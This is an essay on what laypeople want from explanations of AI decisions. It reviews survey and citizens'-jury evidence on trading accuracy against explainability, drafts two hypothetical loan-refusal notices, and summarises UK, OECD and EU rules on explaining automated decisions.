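*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of lay attitudes, with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers told participants that an AI system is explainable if somebody can explain its decisions in non-technical terms. In the first study, 170 Americans each read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was for the system to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The scale ran from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

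The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Half of the participants read that the AI system made the decisions, and the other half read that it only made recommendations to a person. The ratings did not differ significantly between these two groups.

Nussberger and colleagues then repeated the study with representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons, replacing "explainable" with "understandable". On average, Americans rated its importance at 3.70 and Britons at 3.68, between moderately and extremely important. In both countries, ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and almost 0.6 points higher for uses that allocate something scarce than for other uses.

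Nearly all the uses that involved scarcity also involved high stakes, so a fourth study varied the two separately. It had 84 participants and five cases: vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights. In the vaccine case, for example, the flu could be mild or deadly and the vaccine plentiful or scarce. Higher stakes raised the ratings by 0.85 points and scarcity raised them by 0.49, and neither effect depended on the other.

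Asking people to assume that the system is accurate was a good idea because it removes the most obvious use of an explanation, but many other uses remain. An accurate system can still be biased against a group, and someone who is turned down may want to know how to do better next time. Nussberger and colleagues themselves expected scarcity to matter because people want to check that scarce things go to the right recipients by a fair procedure, which is an instrumental reason. The effect of stakes doesn't separate the two kinds of value either, because higher stakes make explanations more useful and, on the argument from respect, also strengthen the duty to give them.

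The next study by Nussberger and colleagues comes closer to separating valuing explanations for their own sake from valuing them for their uses. They asked 261 Americans to rate the importance of explainability for four models that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. The ratings fell only slightly as accuracy rose, and the average was at least 3.72 at every level. If people wanted explanations only to catch mistakes, they should have cared much less about them for the most accurate model, which made a quarter as many mistakes as the least accurate one. Nussberger and colleagues take this as a sign that people value interpretability "in its own right", but the study doesn't establish that. People may still want explanations to catch the mistakes of a model that gets one case in ten wrong, and the study did not remove motives unrelated to accuracy.

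### Giving up an explanation for something else

In the last two studies, 112 and 1,344 Americans moved a slider between an AI system that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On a scale where zero meant indifference and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy, the averages were −0.36 and −0.32. People leaned further towards accuracy when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, although these effects were extremely small in the larger study. So people were most willing to give up explanations in the same kinds of case where they had rated them most important. These results are consistent if higher stakes make people care more about both explanations and accuracy, but especially about accuracy.

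Nussberger and colleagues write that participants "sacrificed" interpretability, which is a stronger word than their results support. Their test statistics imply that answers had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference, and many answers were probably on the explainability side. That is surprising, because the extreme answer on that side meant a system that is never right. Some participants may not have taken the ends of the slider literally, or may have left it near the middle, where it started. On the other hand, the instructions defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which Nussberger and colleagues admit may have made accuracy look more attractive.

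Laypeople could strongly prefer accuracy to explanations and still value explanations for their own sake. Similarly, someone who moves abroad for a better job and sees less of her friends can still value friendship for its own sake. Nor would a refusal to give up explanations show that laypeople value them intrinsically. A person with diabetes might refuse to give up insulin at any price and still want it only to stay alive.

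Choice experiments measure such trade-offs more finely. Respondents repeatedly choose between options that differ in several features, and researchers infer from their choices how much each feature matters to them. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) describes the method as assuming that people pick whichever option gives them the most utility overall. In the usual version of this model, enough of one feature can make up for the lack of another. Someone who thinks she has a right to an explanation may not reason this way, but her choices can only appear in the analysis as a large weight on explanation.

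*Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2021) reports a choice experiment on personal AI assistants with more than 1,000 people in Germany. Participants valued explainability, but minor costs were enough to cancel out its appeal. This is roughly what we would expect from the argument from respect. An assistant works for its user and can't refuse her anything important, so she has little reason to demand that it be accountable to her. The result therefore can't be carried over to a lender that refuses her a loan.

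Researchers can also measure how much people value an explanation by how many more errors they would accept to get one. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 American job seekers choose between two hiring systems eight times. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, whether rejected applicants got a "meaningful explanation", whether they could appeal to a human, and what share of qualified applicants was wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). They also varied in whether applicants could ask for a human evaluation from the start and whether there was an independent bias audit.

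An explanation raised the probability that people would choose a system by 12.8 percentage points, compared with 15.6 for an appeal and 28.5 for cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. Wang and colleagues warn that these figures don't show how much of one feature people would give up for another, but people did value an explanation even when they could have had a more accurate system instead.

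Wang and colleagues also tested whether applicants value fair procedures only because they correct errors. If so, applicants should value an appeal more when the system makes more errors. But the value they placed on an appeal stayed roughly constant across the three error rates, as did the value they placed on a bias audit, an explanation, and the option to ask for a human from the start. Wang and colleagues say only that this is consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake. Applicants may have doubted that an appeal would work at a company whose system was wrong so often, which could have offset their greater need for one.

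A rejected job seeker can use an explanation to write a better application for the next job, whether or not the company was right to reject her. Explanations might therefore be about as useful to her at every error rate. If people value explanations equally across error rates, this could mean that they value them for their own sake or that they mainly want them as career advice.

### Two citizens' juries

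A respondent to an online survey may spend only a few seconds on each answer. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied people who had five days to think. In February 2019, two citizens' juries met in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members chosen to resemble the English population. They listened to expert witnesses and questioned them, discussed four scenarios and then voted on which of three systems to use in each:

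- System A was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions fully.
- System B was as accurate as an expert and could say which factors were important, but not how.
- System C was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

| Scenario | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
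| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors strongly favoured accuracy in healthcare but not elsewhere. In the criminal justice scenario, which was partly about predicting whether people would reoffend, 28 of the 36 gave up some accuracy to get at least a partial explanation. The recruitment result is less certain because the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B.

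Most of the reasons the jurors recorded for wanting explanations were instrumental, and only a few suggest that an explanation matters apart from its uses.

| Reason for wanting an explanation | Scenario | Kind of value |
|---|---|---|
| A patient could learn how to avoid another stroke | Stroke | Instrumental |
| A rejected candidate could improve her chances next time | Recruitment | Instrumental |
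| An offender would know what to work on in rehabilitation | Criminal justice | Instrumental |
| People could find and correct bias | Kidneys, recruitment, criminal justice | Instrumental |
| Patients have a right to know how the system reached its result | Stroke | Possibly intrinsic |
| The authorities and the offender could have a better dialogue | Criminal justice | Possibly constitutive |

Even the last two are ambiguous, because a right to know may exist because knowing is useful, and a better dialogue may lead to better rehabilitation. People who have to persuade others can also be expected to mention benefits, since "it would help her get a job" is easier to defend in a group than "she ought to know".

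In the kidney scenario, jurors accepted a match that nobody could explain but still wanted a doctor to tell the patient and answer her questions. This sounds like a concern for respect, and it suggests that the way someone delivers a decision could give people some of what they want from an explanation.

The jurors seem to have thought mostly about patients who would get a kidney. Someone in the Coventry group discussions said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". A patient whom the system keeps passing over is in a very different position, more like the refused loan applicant's. According to *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), counterfactual explanations are unpopular unless they follow a bad outcome, such as a refused loan.

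The witnesses may also have widened the gap between the scenarios. For the healthcare scenarios, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people who have had strokes. For the other two, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected candidate or a defendant. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge this difference. It probably made the importance of accuracy more vivid in the medical cases, while in the others nobody could describe what it was like to get a decision without reasons.

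### Surveys about medical AI

Results from other surveys about medicine are less consistent. In two choice experiments, in Denmark and Singapore, the public cared most about whether a doctor takes responsibility for an AI system's suggestions, and next about whether the system is explainable. In the Singapore survey, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the quality of the system mattered less than either. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients also gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%).

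In Germany, however, reliability mattered most. Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, gave 3,030 people descriptions of a hospital that used AI and varied its features at random. Reliability accounted for up to 10.5% of the variation in people's attitudes and transparency for up to 4%. But "transparency" here meant that doctors could trace how the system worked and that somebody monitored it. The descriptions didn't mention an explanation for the patient, so the result shows how much laypeople value transparency for experts.

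Part of the disagreement may come from the method. In a choice experiment, a feature's measured importance depends on how widely the researchers vary it. Wang and colleagues varied the error rate between 10% and 30%, and accuracy counted for more than twice as much as explanation. If they had varied it only between 10% and 15%, and its effect was proportional, accuracy would have been worth about 7 percentage points and explanation would have looked almost twice as important as accuracy. A claim that the public cares more about explanations than about accuracy, or the reverse, means little without the range tested for each.

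The surveys of doctors also don't fit neatly with the idea that experts value transparency instrumentally. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the physicians weren't asked to give up any accuracy for it. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation of electrocardiograms* reports interviews with clinicians who read heart traces. Most didn't particularly want to understand how an algorithm reached its decision, provided it was highly accurate, and one said they would rather know less in practice. This attitude is instrumental, but it leads to indifference about explanations, and the studies of how overseers rely on AI show why that could be dangerous.

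Nussberger and colleagues made a more direct comparison in an exploratory experiment. They asked whether people who took the perspective of the affected patient valued interpretability differently from people who took the perspective of the person responsible for the decision, and found no difference. The participants only imagined these roles, but the result doesn't support the idea that people in the two roles have different values.

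### What users and builders of generative AI want

Generative AI produces text, images or other content. Most people who use it are not waiting for it to decide anything about them, so they may want different things from transparency than a loan applicant does. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users, 94 people who build AI systems or products and 56 policymakers between October 2025 and April 2026, and held a focus group with 20 of the users.

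All three groups cared most about whether outputs are accurate and whether their personal data stays private. Users were more likely than the others to prioritise accuracy. Builders were more likely than users to prioritise understanding how a system works, which is almost the reverse of what we would expect from the simple pairing. Smith and colleagues conclude from the focus group that users value transparency as a way to check whether they can trust an output and the company behind it.

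This conclusion fits what the users said, but the survey could hardly have found anything else, because its questions were about which goals transparency should achieve. Someone who wants to understand a system for its own sake has no goal to name. The participants were also users who could check an answer elsewhere or close the program. Unlike people whom a system has refused, they had no refusal to complain about, so the survey is weak evidence about decision subjects.

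The survey is better evidence about whose needs companies currently meet. 28% of users said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders. On average, users rated 13 kinds of information about as important as builders did, but were much less likely to say the information was available. The biggest gap for users was in indications of how confident the system is. Builders may know where to look, since 73% of them had heard of or used system cards, the documents in which companies describe a system's training, performance and risks, compared with 29% of users.

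Needs also changed with the task. When users imagined a low-stakes request for information, 12% chose a statement of what the system should not be used for as one of their three most useful features, compared with 44% when they imagined asking about their health. This difference might not have shown up in ratings alone, because the average score for every kind of information, in every group, was between 3.97 and 4.75 out of 5.

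### A question that would isolate intrinsic value

Researchers could test whether people value an explanation for its own sake by taking away its uses one at a time. They could write five versions of a story about a woman who is denied a loan, each adding to the one before, and show each respondent one version at random.

| Version | What it adds | Motive it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lender refuses her a loan and gives no reason. | None |
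| 2 | Independent reviewers have checked her record and the lender's formula and found no mistake or bias. | Catching errors and unfairness |
| 3 | Nobody can reopen the decision, and she will never apply for credit again. | Contestation and recourse |
| 4 | The lender has closed and deleted its formula, and nobody will study the case. | Protecting other applicants |
| 5 | She has stopped thinking about the refusal, and knowing the reason would make her feel no better or worse. | Peace of mind |

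Every respondent would then say whether it would have been better, worse or no different if the lender had explained its decision when it refused her. If the share who answer "better" falls almost to zero by the fifth version, people value explanations as a means to something else. If it levels off well above zero, the remaining share may well reflect another kind of value. Follow-up questions could use the leaked file from the outcomes-fixed test to find out whether respondents care that she knows the truth or that the lender tells her.

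The main difficulty is that respondents may not believe what they read. Someone who distrusts lenders will suspect a mistake no matter how many reviewers have checked. Researchers could ask people afterwards how likely they think a mistake was, but excluding the sceptics would leave a sample of unusually trusting people. It would be better to vary the strength of the assurance at random. Some descriptions could mention one reviewer and others three, including one appointed by a consumer group. If people care less about the explanation as the assurance gets stronger, at least part of their concern was suspicion of a mistake.

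Some people also think that more information is always better. To detect this, researchers could ask whether the lender should have told the woman the average debts of its other applicants, which nobody thinks it owes her. Support for an explanation would count only to the extent that it exceeds support for disclosing those averages. To test the pairing of laypeople with intrinsic value, researchers would put the same questions to people who build or audit credit models, and in some versions the refused applicant would be such an expert. If the pairing is right, people will see less of a loss when the applicant is an expert.

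About 390 people per version, or nearly 2,000 in all, would be enough for the survey to distinguish reliably between 50% and 40% answering "better". That is roughly the size of Wang's sample. The idea behind the survey also has a precedent in 1990 research by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, which Wang and colleagues cite. They found that having a say made people judge a procedure fairer, even when their input came too late to change the decision.

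A version with real money would not rely on participants' imagination. Researchers could let an algorithm decide who gets a small bonus, make the decision final, and offer those who miss out a choice between the reasons and 20 pence. Some would surely choose the reasons. But people also pay to learn the answer to a riddle, so this would measure curiosity as well as any sense that somebody ought to give them an explanation.

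### What people want and what others owe them

Even a perfect survey would show only what people value. Many respondents might want the woman to have an explanation without thinking the lender did anything wrong, so researchers should ask about wrongdoing separately. The answers would still be opinions about what the lender owes her, and most people could be wrong about that.

A lack of interest in explanations is just as inconclusive. Some jurors saw little need to explain a stroke diagnosis because doctors don't usually explain how they reach one, and one juror noted that patients don't usually ask. People who have never had explanations may not miss them, but their low expectations are a poor argument for withholding them.

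van der Veer and colleagues suggest that a universal right to explanations might go against citizens' preferences and interests, and that policymakers should set different rules for different fields. This is reasonable advice for a health service that can only buy one system for matching kidneys, since 33 of 36 jurors wanted the most accurate one. But a majority can't give up a claim on behalf of a patient who disagrees. If patients have a claim to an explanation, the health service needs a justification for overriding it, such as the lives that a more accurate system would save. Where a system can explain its decisions at no cost to accuracy, there is nothing to override, and patients who don't want the explanation can simply decline it.

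Attitudes bear more directly on what people are owed in one respect, because what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, as it does with greetings. If nearly everyone in a country regards an unexplained refusal as an insult, a lender that knows this and sends one anyway is insulting its applicants, even if the same letter would be unremarkable elsewhere. A survey can help a lender find out what its applicants would recognise as an answer, though it can't establish that people with power owe one to those they have power over.

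## Choosing the contents of an explanation for laypeople

When a lender explains why it refused a loan, what the letter should contain depends on the purpose of the explanation. Applicants need different information depending on whether they want to apply again, suspect a mistake or only want to know what happened.

### From grounds to contents

| Ground for explaining | What the explanation should contain | What is still needed if nothing can be changed |
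|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Several changes within the person's power that would lead to a different decision, and how long the rule will last | Nothing |
| Contesting a mistake | The facts used, their sources, the reasons, and a route of appeal | The facts and the reasons |
| Contesting the rule | Why the rule exists, how it affects different groups, and who could change it | Why the rule exists |
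| Legitimacy | The system's purpose, the standard it has to meet, and a responsible person | All of it, though the organisation can publish it once for everyone |
| Knowing the truth about one's own life | The true reasons, why they count, and what the decision does and doesn't imply about the person | All of it |
| Respect | The same reasons, given by the organisation in words the person can follow, and someone who will answer for them | All of it |

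The first four rows follow from the arguments of Vredenburgh, Vaassen and Lazar, and the last two from the case for intrinsic or constitutive value.

Many changes aren't within the person's power. The refused applicant can't undo her two missed payments. If the lender counts every missed payment on record, however old, she can only reduce her debts and wait, and a letter telling her she needed a cleaner record would be accurate but useless for recourse. In the lender's formula, each extra year of credit history makes up for 2.5 percentage points of debt, so she could get a loan now with debts at 10% of her income, in two years at 15%, or in four years at 20%.

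Only the intrinsic conception requires the lender to give the applicant true reasons when she can't use them, to correct the impression that it saw her as someone who doesn't pay her debts, and to provide someone who will talk to her when nothing is in dispute.

The intrinsic conception also makes some contents unnecessary. A loan applicant who will never borrow again doesn't need to know that each missed payment adds 0.6 to the log-odds, where the lender got its data, or how often it makes mistakes about each group, let alone see the code. The weights would help an applicant who wanted to try out different combinations of debts and credit history, and an auditor needs all of this information. So the reasons for providing technical details are instrumental, although people often demand them in the name of a right to know.

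Giving the true reasons for a refusal is hard, even with three inputs. The feature attribution ranked missed payments first, and the counterfactuals listed ways to get approved, but neither shows which facts were enough for a refusal. Suppose the reference applicant, with debts at 30% of income and five years of history, is typical of the people who apply. With two missed payments, that applicant would have a 14.2% chance of default, so the lender would refuse her. The lender would also have refused the actual applicant if she had missed no payments, because her high debts and short history together give an 11.9% chance of default. High debts alone (8.3%) or a short history alone (6.9%) would not have led to a refusal.

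The lender therefore had two sets of reasons, either of which would have been enough. It can explain this in two sentences without mentioning any weights, and it can check these statements by running the formula on altered applications. The same check would work for a complex model, because the lender only needs to see the outputs.

### Reasons or mechanism

An explanation like this gives reasons without showing how the system works inside. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that reasons are enough, since nobody asks for more from a human decision-maker, though some people would say that such an explanation stops too early. The paper uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design (how the parts work together), and by beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional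 stance. If Mary stays in on a Saturday night, we explain it by saying that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A description of her neurons would be enormously long and wouldn't help anyone understand why she stayed in. Judges explain their sentences in the same way, and can't describe how their brains gave each factor its weight.

People are also often wrong about their own reasons. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed young person than for someone unshaven. Yet in 2018 a House of Lords committee said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues call this a double standard. They support a right to explanation and higher standards when the stakes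 are higher, but they want the same standard for people and machines unless the machines are much more accurate and fair.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the double standard argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. The second premise looks doubtful. If a parole board can't say why it keeps someone in prison, that is a reason to demand more transparency from the board, and hardly a reason to demand less from the software that replaces it.

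But Zerilli and colleagues seem right that laypeople don't need to know the mechanism, and the argument from respect leads to the same conclusion. A lender that is accountable to an applicant owes her its reasons for refusing her, and a diagram of a neural network would not give her those reasons.

Zerilli and colleagues' proposal for the machine's equivalent of reasons is less convincing. They suggest telling people how heavily the system weighed each factor, and they particularly like two of the explanation styles that Binns and colleagues drew up for car insurance. One puts plus or minus signs next to factors such as age and night driving. The other describes what would have qualified the driver for the cheapest price. Neither explains why a factor should count. When a loan officer mentions missed payments, the applicant can work out for herself why they matter. If a lender's model used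 the fruit she eats for breakfast, she couldn't work out why from a minus sign next to "bananas". Zerilli and colleagues say that practical reasons justify an action, so by their own standard an explanation of a loan decision should connect each factor with repaying the loan.

A lender may not notice that this connection is missing, because people often accept an empty reason. Zerilli and colleagues describe a 1978 study by Langer and others in which people tried to jump the queue for a photocopier. They succeeded more often when they added "because I have to make copies", although everyone in the queue had to make copies. A letter that refuses someone "because you did not meet our lending criteria" gives a similarly empty reason, which people may also accept, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the letter explains the decision.

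Peters (2022) disputes the first premise in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, arguing that the reasons people give for their decisions affect what they do next. Suppose a recruiter tells an applicant that she rejected him for lack of work experience. If she then hires someone with even less, people will call her inconsistent, so she has a motive to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave. Peters calls this the regulative function of reasons.

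Giving a reason can shape a person's later choices even if the reason was invented. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the pictures. Many people gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Defenders of opaque AI cite this as evidence that people are opaque too. Peters points to the follow-up, in which people who saw the same two faces again kept choosing the one they had defended.

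Software that explains an opaque model from the outside has no such effect on the model. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity. Age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, so the explanation software reports that the system used age. Predictions of the system's outputs based on this explanation will often be correct, but the explanation is false and will stay false unless a programmer notices. People used to the reasons humans give may trust it anyway, so Peters wants them to know that nothing makes the system's later behaviour conform to the explanation.

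This reply works for future applicants, but it does little for someone who has already been rejected. If the recruiter invented her reason, the first applicant got a false account of his rejection, however consistent she is afterwards. Peters accepts that giving a reason can't change what caused a past decision. For someone who wants the truth about their own life, a reason invented by a human is no better than one invented by a machine.

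Peters also compares a single person with a single system and sets aside combinations of the two. A lender is such a combination, and it can make commitments that its software can't. It can promise to treat any decision that doesn't fit its stated reasons as an error, to test for such errors by altering the inputs, and to repair or withdraw the model if it finds any. In the reoffending case, changing a person's age while keeping their ethnicity the same would expose the false explanation. A lender that makes and keeps this promise restores much of what Peters finds missing.

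Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. For a refusal letter, though, the choice of standard matters less than it seems, because the applicant needs true reasons she can follow whether a person or an algorithm made the decision.

### What official checklists include

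Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and its national institute for data science and AI wrote the most detailed checklist for this purpose. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* is advice for organisations on explaining decisions to the people they affect. It covers six types of explanation, most of which the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* defines briefly:

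- **Rationale:** the reasons for the decision, in accessible, non-technical language.
- **Responsibility:** who is answerable for the system and its decisions.
- **Data:** what data the organisation used in this decision, and how.
- **Fairness:** what it did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
- **Safety and performance:** what it did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
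- **Impact:** what it did to consider and monitor the system's effects on the individual and society.

According to the ICO's *Explaining AI decisions part 2*, prioritising rationale and responsibility will be useful in most cases. The argument from respect requires the same two types. The Alan Turing Institute adds that if a person made the decision with an AI system's help, the explanation should cover how and why that person reached it. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, welcomed the draft and noted that some of the six types apply to the whole system. A lender can publish those explanations once and keep its letters short.

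Recourse isn't one of the six types, so a lender that worked through them mechanically could forget to tell applicants how to get a different decision. The last three types also mostly describe steps the organisation took. *Transparency for AI systems* objects to this kind of transparency because knowing how people developed a system isn't enough to predict what the finished system is like. It proposes telling the public which values the designers considered and how far the system realises them. As well as saying that it tested for bias, the hypothetical lender would then have to report that 5% of its borrowers in each group defaulted, and that it doesn't know how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

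The British guidance may soon change. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* states that the guidance is good practice, not a statutory code. The ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, and it was still under review in July 2026. The ICO (2026) also consulted on separate draft guidance about automated decisions until 29 May. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), the ICO must now prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, which the firm expected later in 2026.

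The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* is shorter and applies to AI in general. It says organisations should tell people when they are dealing with AI and, where "feasible and useful", explain in plain language the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output, so that the people affected can understand it. Separately, organisations should give anyone adversely affected the information they need to challenge the output. The principle suggests that an organisation might explain why similar-looking cases had different outcomes, which is often what a refused applicant wants to know. It also says transparency does not generally extend to source code.

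Listing understanding separately from challenge allows explanations that only help people understand, although the word "useful" partly limits this. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) is more restrictive. It covers public services such as benefits and parking fines, and calls transparency meaningful if it is technically possible, connects with people's own lives and supports action. This is a good corrective to technical documents that nobody outside the organisation can use. But by this definition, no explanation could be meaningful to the woman whose refusal nobody can change. The requirement to support action should therefore apply only where action is possible.

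### Which styles people prefer

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six styles of explanation for the same decision. In 2022 they gave each of 698 Americans one of six scenarios: a refused loan, a delayed drive, a good or bad medical result, or a good or bad film recommendation. Each participant then ranked the six styles. One style listed all the causes, and another described what would have changed the outcome. A third contrasted the person with someone who got the opposite result, and a fourth contrasted her with her own past. The last two described a similar person who got the same result, one in more detail than the other.

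The complete list came first overall for trust, usefulness and understanding of the decision, although people found it harder to pick out what mattered in it. For the refused loan, however, people preferred the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful applicant. For the delayed drive, a comparison with the usual journey did about as well as the complete list. The comparison was that drivers would be 20 minutes late because of last night's snow, while there was no snow on their usual trips.

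This supports giving recourse a prominent place in a loan refusal. The lender has only three facts to report, so it can also list them all without overwhelming anyone. Comparisons with other people are riskier. Of the participants who commented on them, 14 said they disliked being compared with others, while 17 liked being compared with typical people or people similar to them. A lender can leave these comparisons out unless someone asks for them. Six participants also said that explanations shouldn't sound cold or sarcastic.

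However, preferences are a poor guide to which reasons to give. Many participants favoured explanations that mentioned something they already believed was important. In the loan scenario, one wrote that being unemployed was the most critical problem and that no other reason mattered. A lender that always blamed low income would probably please such people, whether or not income affected the refusal. Some participants also considered details such as age or marital status irrelevant or intrusive. If a lender did use age, leaving it out of the letter would make the explanation less accurate, even though more people would like it.

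Ahn and Alikhani asked people what they liked and what they felt they understood, but didn't check whether they had understood it. The participants were also only imagining being refused a loan, and someone who has just been refused one may read a complete list less patiently.

### Two notices for the refused applicant

The lender in the worked case could write two notices from these contents. Notice A includes only what the applicant can use to get a better decision or object to this one. Notice B also includes information the lender would owe her even if she couldn't use it for either purpose. The case is invented, including the reason for the 10% limit.

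| Line | Notice A: instrumental value alone | Notice B: both kinds of value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | We have refused your loan application. We used a formula, and no loan officer reviewed the result. | The same |
| 2. Facts | Your debts are 45% of your income (from your application form). You have two missed payments and one year of credit history (from your credit record). | The same |
| 3. Reasons | – | Your missed payments were enough for us to refuse you, even if your debts and credit history had been typical. Your debts and short history together were also enough, even without the missed payments. We count these facts because borrowers with records like these have more often failed to repay us. |
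| 4. What it means | – | We think you would probably have repaid the loan. Our estimate, which is rough because we have little experience with records like yours, is that 3 in 10 people in your position would not. We refuse anyone whose risk is above 1 in 10, because we would lose money on those loans. |
| 5. Mistakes | If any of these facts is wrong, send us proof by 30 November. A loan officer will correct it and decide again. | The same |
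| 6. Next time | We would approve you now if your debts were 10% of your income, or in two years if they were 15% and you had missed no more payments. We will keep this rule for at least three years. | The same |
| 7. The rule | Our website explains why we use this rule and how it affects different groups. You can complain about it to the ombudsman. | The same |
| 8. Who answers | Loan Enquiries Team | I am responsible for the formula and the limit. Please call me if you would like to talk about the decision, even if you don't want to dispute it. Anna Reid, Head of Lending |

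Five of the eight lines are the same, so the two conceptions lead to explanations with more similar contents than one might expect from the philosophical dispute. Most of what a layperson needs for practical purposes also helps her understand what happened.

Line 3 has some practical use, because the applicant learns from it that paying off part of her debts won't be enough. But she can learn what would be enough from line 6, so a designer who cared only about results might cut line 3 to shorten the letter. On the intrinsic conception, line 3 is the most important line in the letter, since it is the only one that explains why the lender refused her.

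Line 4 hardly affects what she can do. She might use it to argue that the limit is too strict, but she could make the same argument using the website. Its main purpose is to keep the letter from misleading her about what the lender thinks of her. It also discloses that the lender's estimate is weak, which is uncomfortable for the lender.

The notices differ in who is speaking in line 8. An enquiries team can correct a mistake, so nobody has to sign Notice A on instrumental grounds. But someone who set the limit can defend it, admit its faults and listen to what the applicant says about it, even if the answer remains no.

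The two conceptions also differ in what the lender may emphasise. Suppose the lender learns that applicants are more likely to reduce their debts if the letter attributes the refusal to their debts and doesn't mention their missed payments. If the explanation is only a means to getting people approved, the lender has a reason to send that letter. Under Notice B it may not, because the letter would misreport why it refused the applicant.

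Notice B is much longer, which could cause some applicants to miss the deadline in line 5. The lender could put the deadline at the top or send the practical information on a separate page. It shouldn't drop lines 3 and 4 without first finding out whether they actually cause applicants to miss the deadline.

### The refusal nobody can change

For the woman whose refusal nobody can change, lines 5, 6 and 7 have no purpose. Notice A would shrink to the decision and three facts, and strictly speaking there would be no reason to send even those. Notice B still has something to say:

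> We refused your application for a loan to buy your flat, and I know that the flat has now been sold. We can't change the decision, but I want to tell you why we made it.
>
> Your debts were 45% of your income, you had missed two payments and you had one year of credit history. The missed payments were enough for us to refuse you, even if everything else had been typical. Your debts and short history together were also enough. Borrowers with records like these have more often failed to repay us.
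>
> We thought you would probably have repaid the loan. But we estimated a 3 in 10 chance that you would not, and we refuse everyone above 1 in 10 because we would lose money on those loans. I set that limit. We used a formula to apply it, and nobody considered your application individually.
>
> If you would like to talk about this, please call me. It won't change the result, but I will answer your questions.
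>
> Anna Reid, Head of Lending

The letter leaves out the counterfactuals, although participants in Ahn and Alikhani's survey preferred them for a refused loan because they could act on them. This woman can only learn that she would have her flat if she had paid off more of her debts, and she may not want to dwell on that. If she calls and asks, Reid should tell her, since the letter leaves this out only to spare her.

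The letter also states plainly that nobody considered her as an individual. This may hurt her, but leaving it out would make the letter less honest.

Language models can now largely word an explanation to suit a particular person's knowledge and situation, which a post for the trade association techUK (2020) said an AI system couldn't do. A lender could reasonably use one to put the letter into simpler English or another language. But the reasons still have to come from the formula and the lender's actual policy. If the model made them sound more considerate than they were, the explanation would be false.

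Reid would also have to answer the phone. The lender refused 800 of the 2,000 applicants in the auditor's file. If one in ten of those refused called and each call took 15 minutes, she would spend 20 hours on the phone. If the lender won't spend that time, it should take out the last paragraph, because an empty promise to answer would be worse than the one-line refusal.

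## Checking what the law requires for each audience

A real lender choosing between Notice A and Notice B would also have to obey the law, which has separate rules for experts and laypeople. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 covers what the people who run and oversee a risky system must know about it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and one article of the AI Act cover what an affected person can ask for. Since the 1970s, the United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

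### Information for overseers

The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. It calls the organisation that develops a system the provider and the one that uses it the deployer. Under Article 13, which the European Commission's *Article 13* page gives in its current form, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider also has to supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions. These cover:

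- the system's purpose, and how accurate it was in testing;
- foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate or endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including misuse;
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and information about its training and test data;
- where applicable, what it can do to help explain its outputs;
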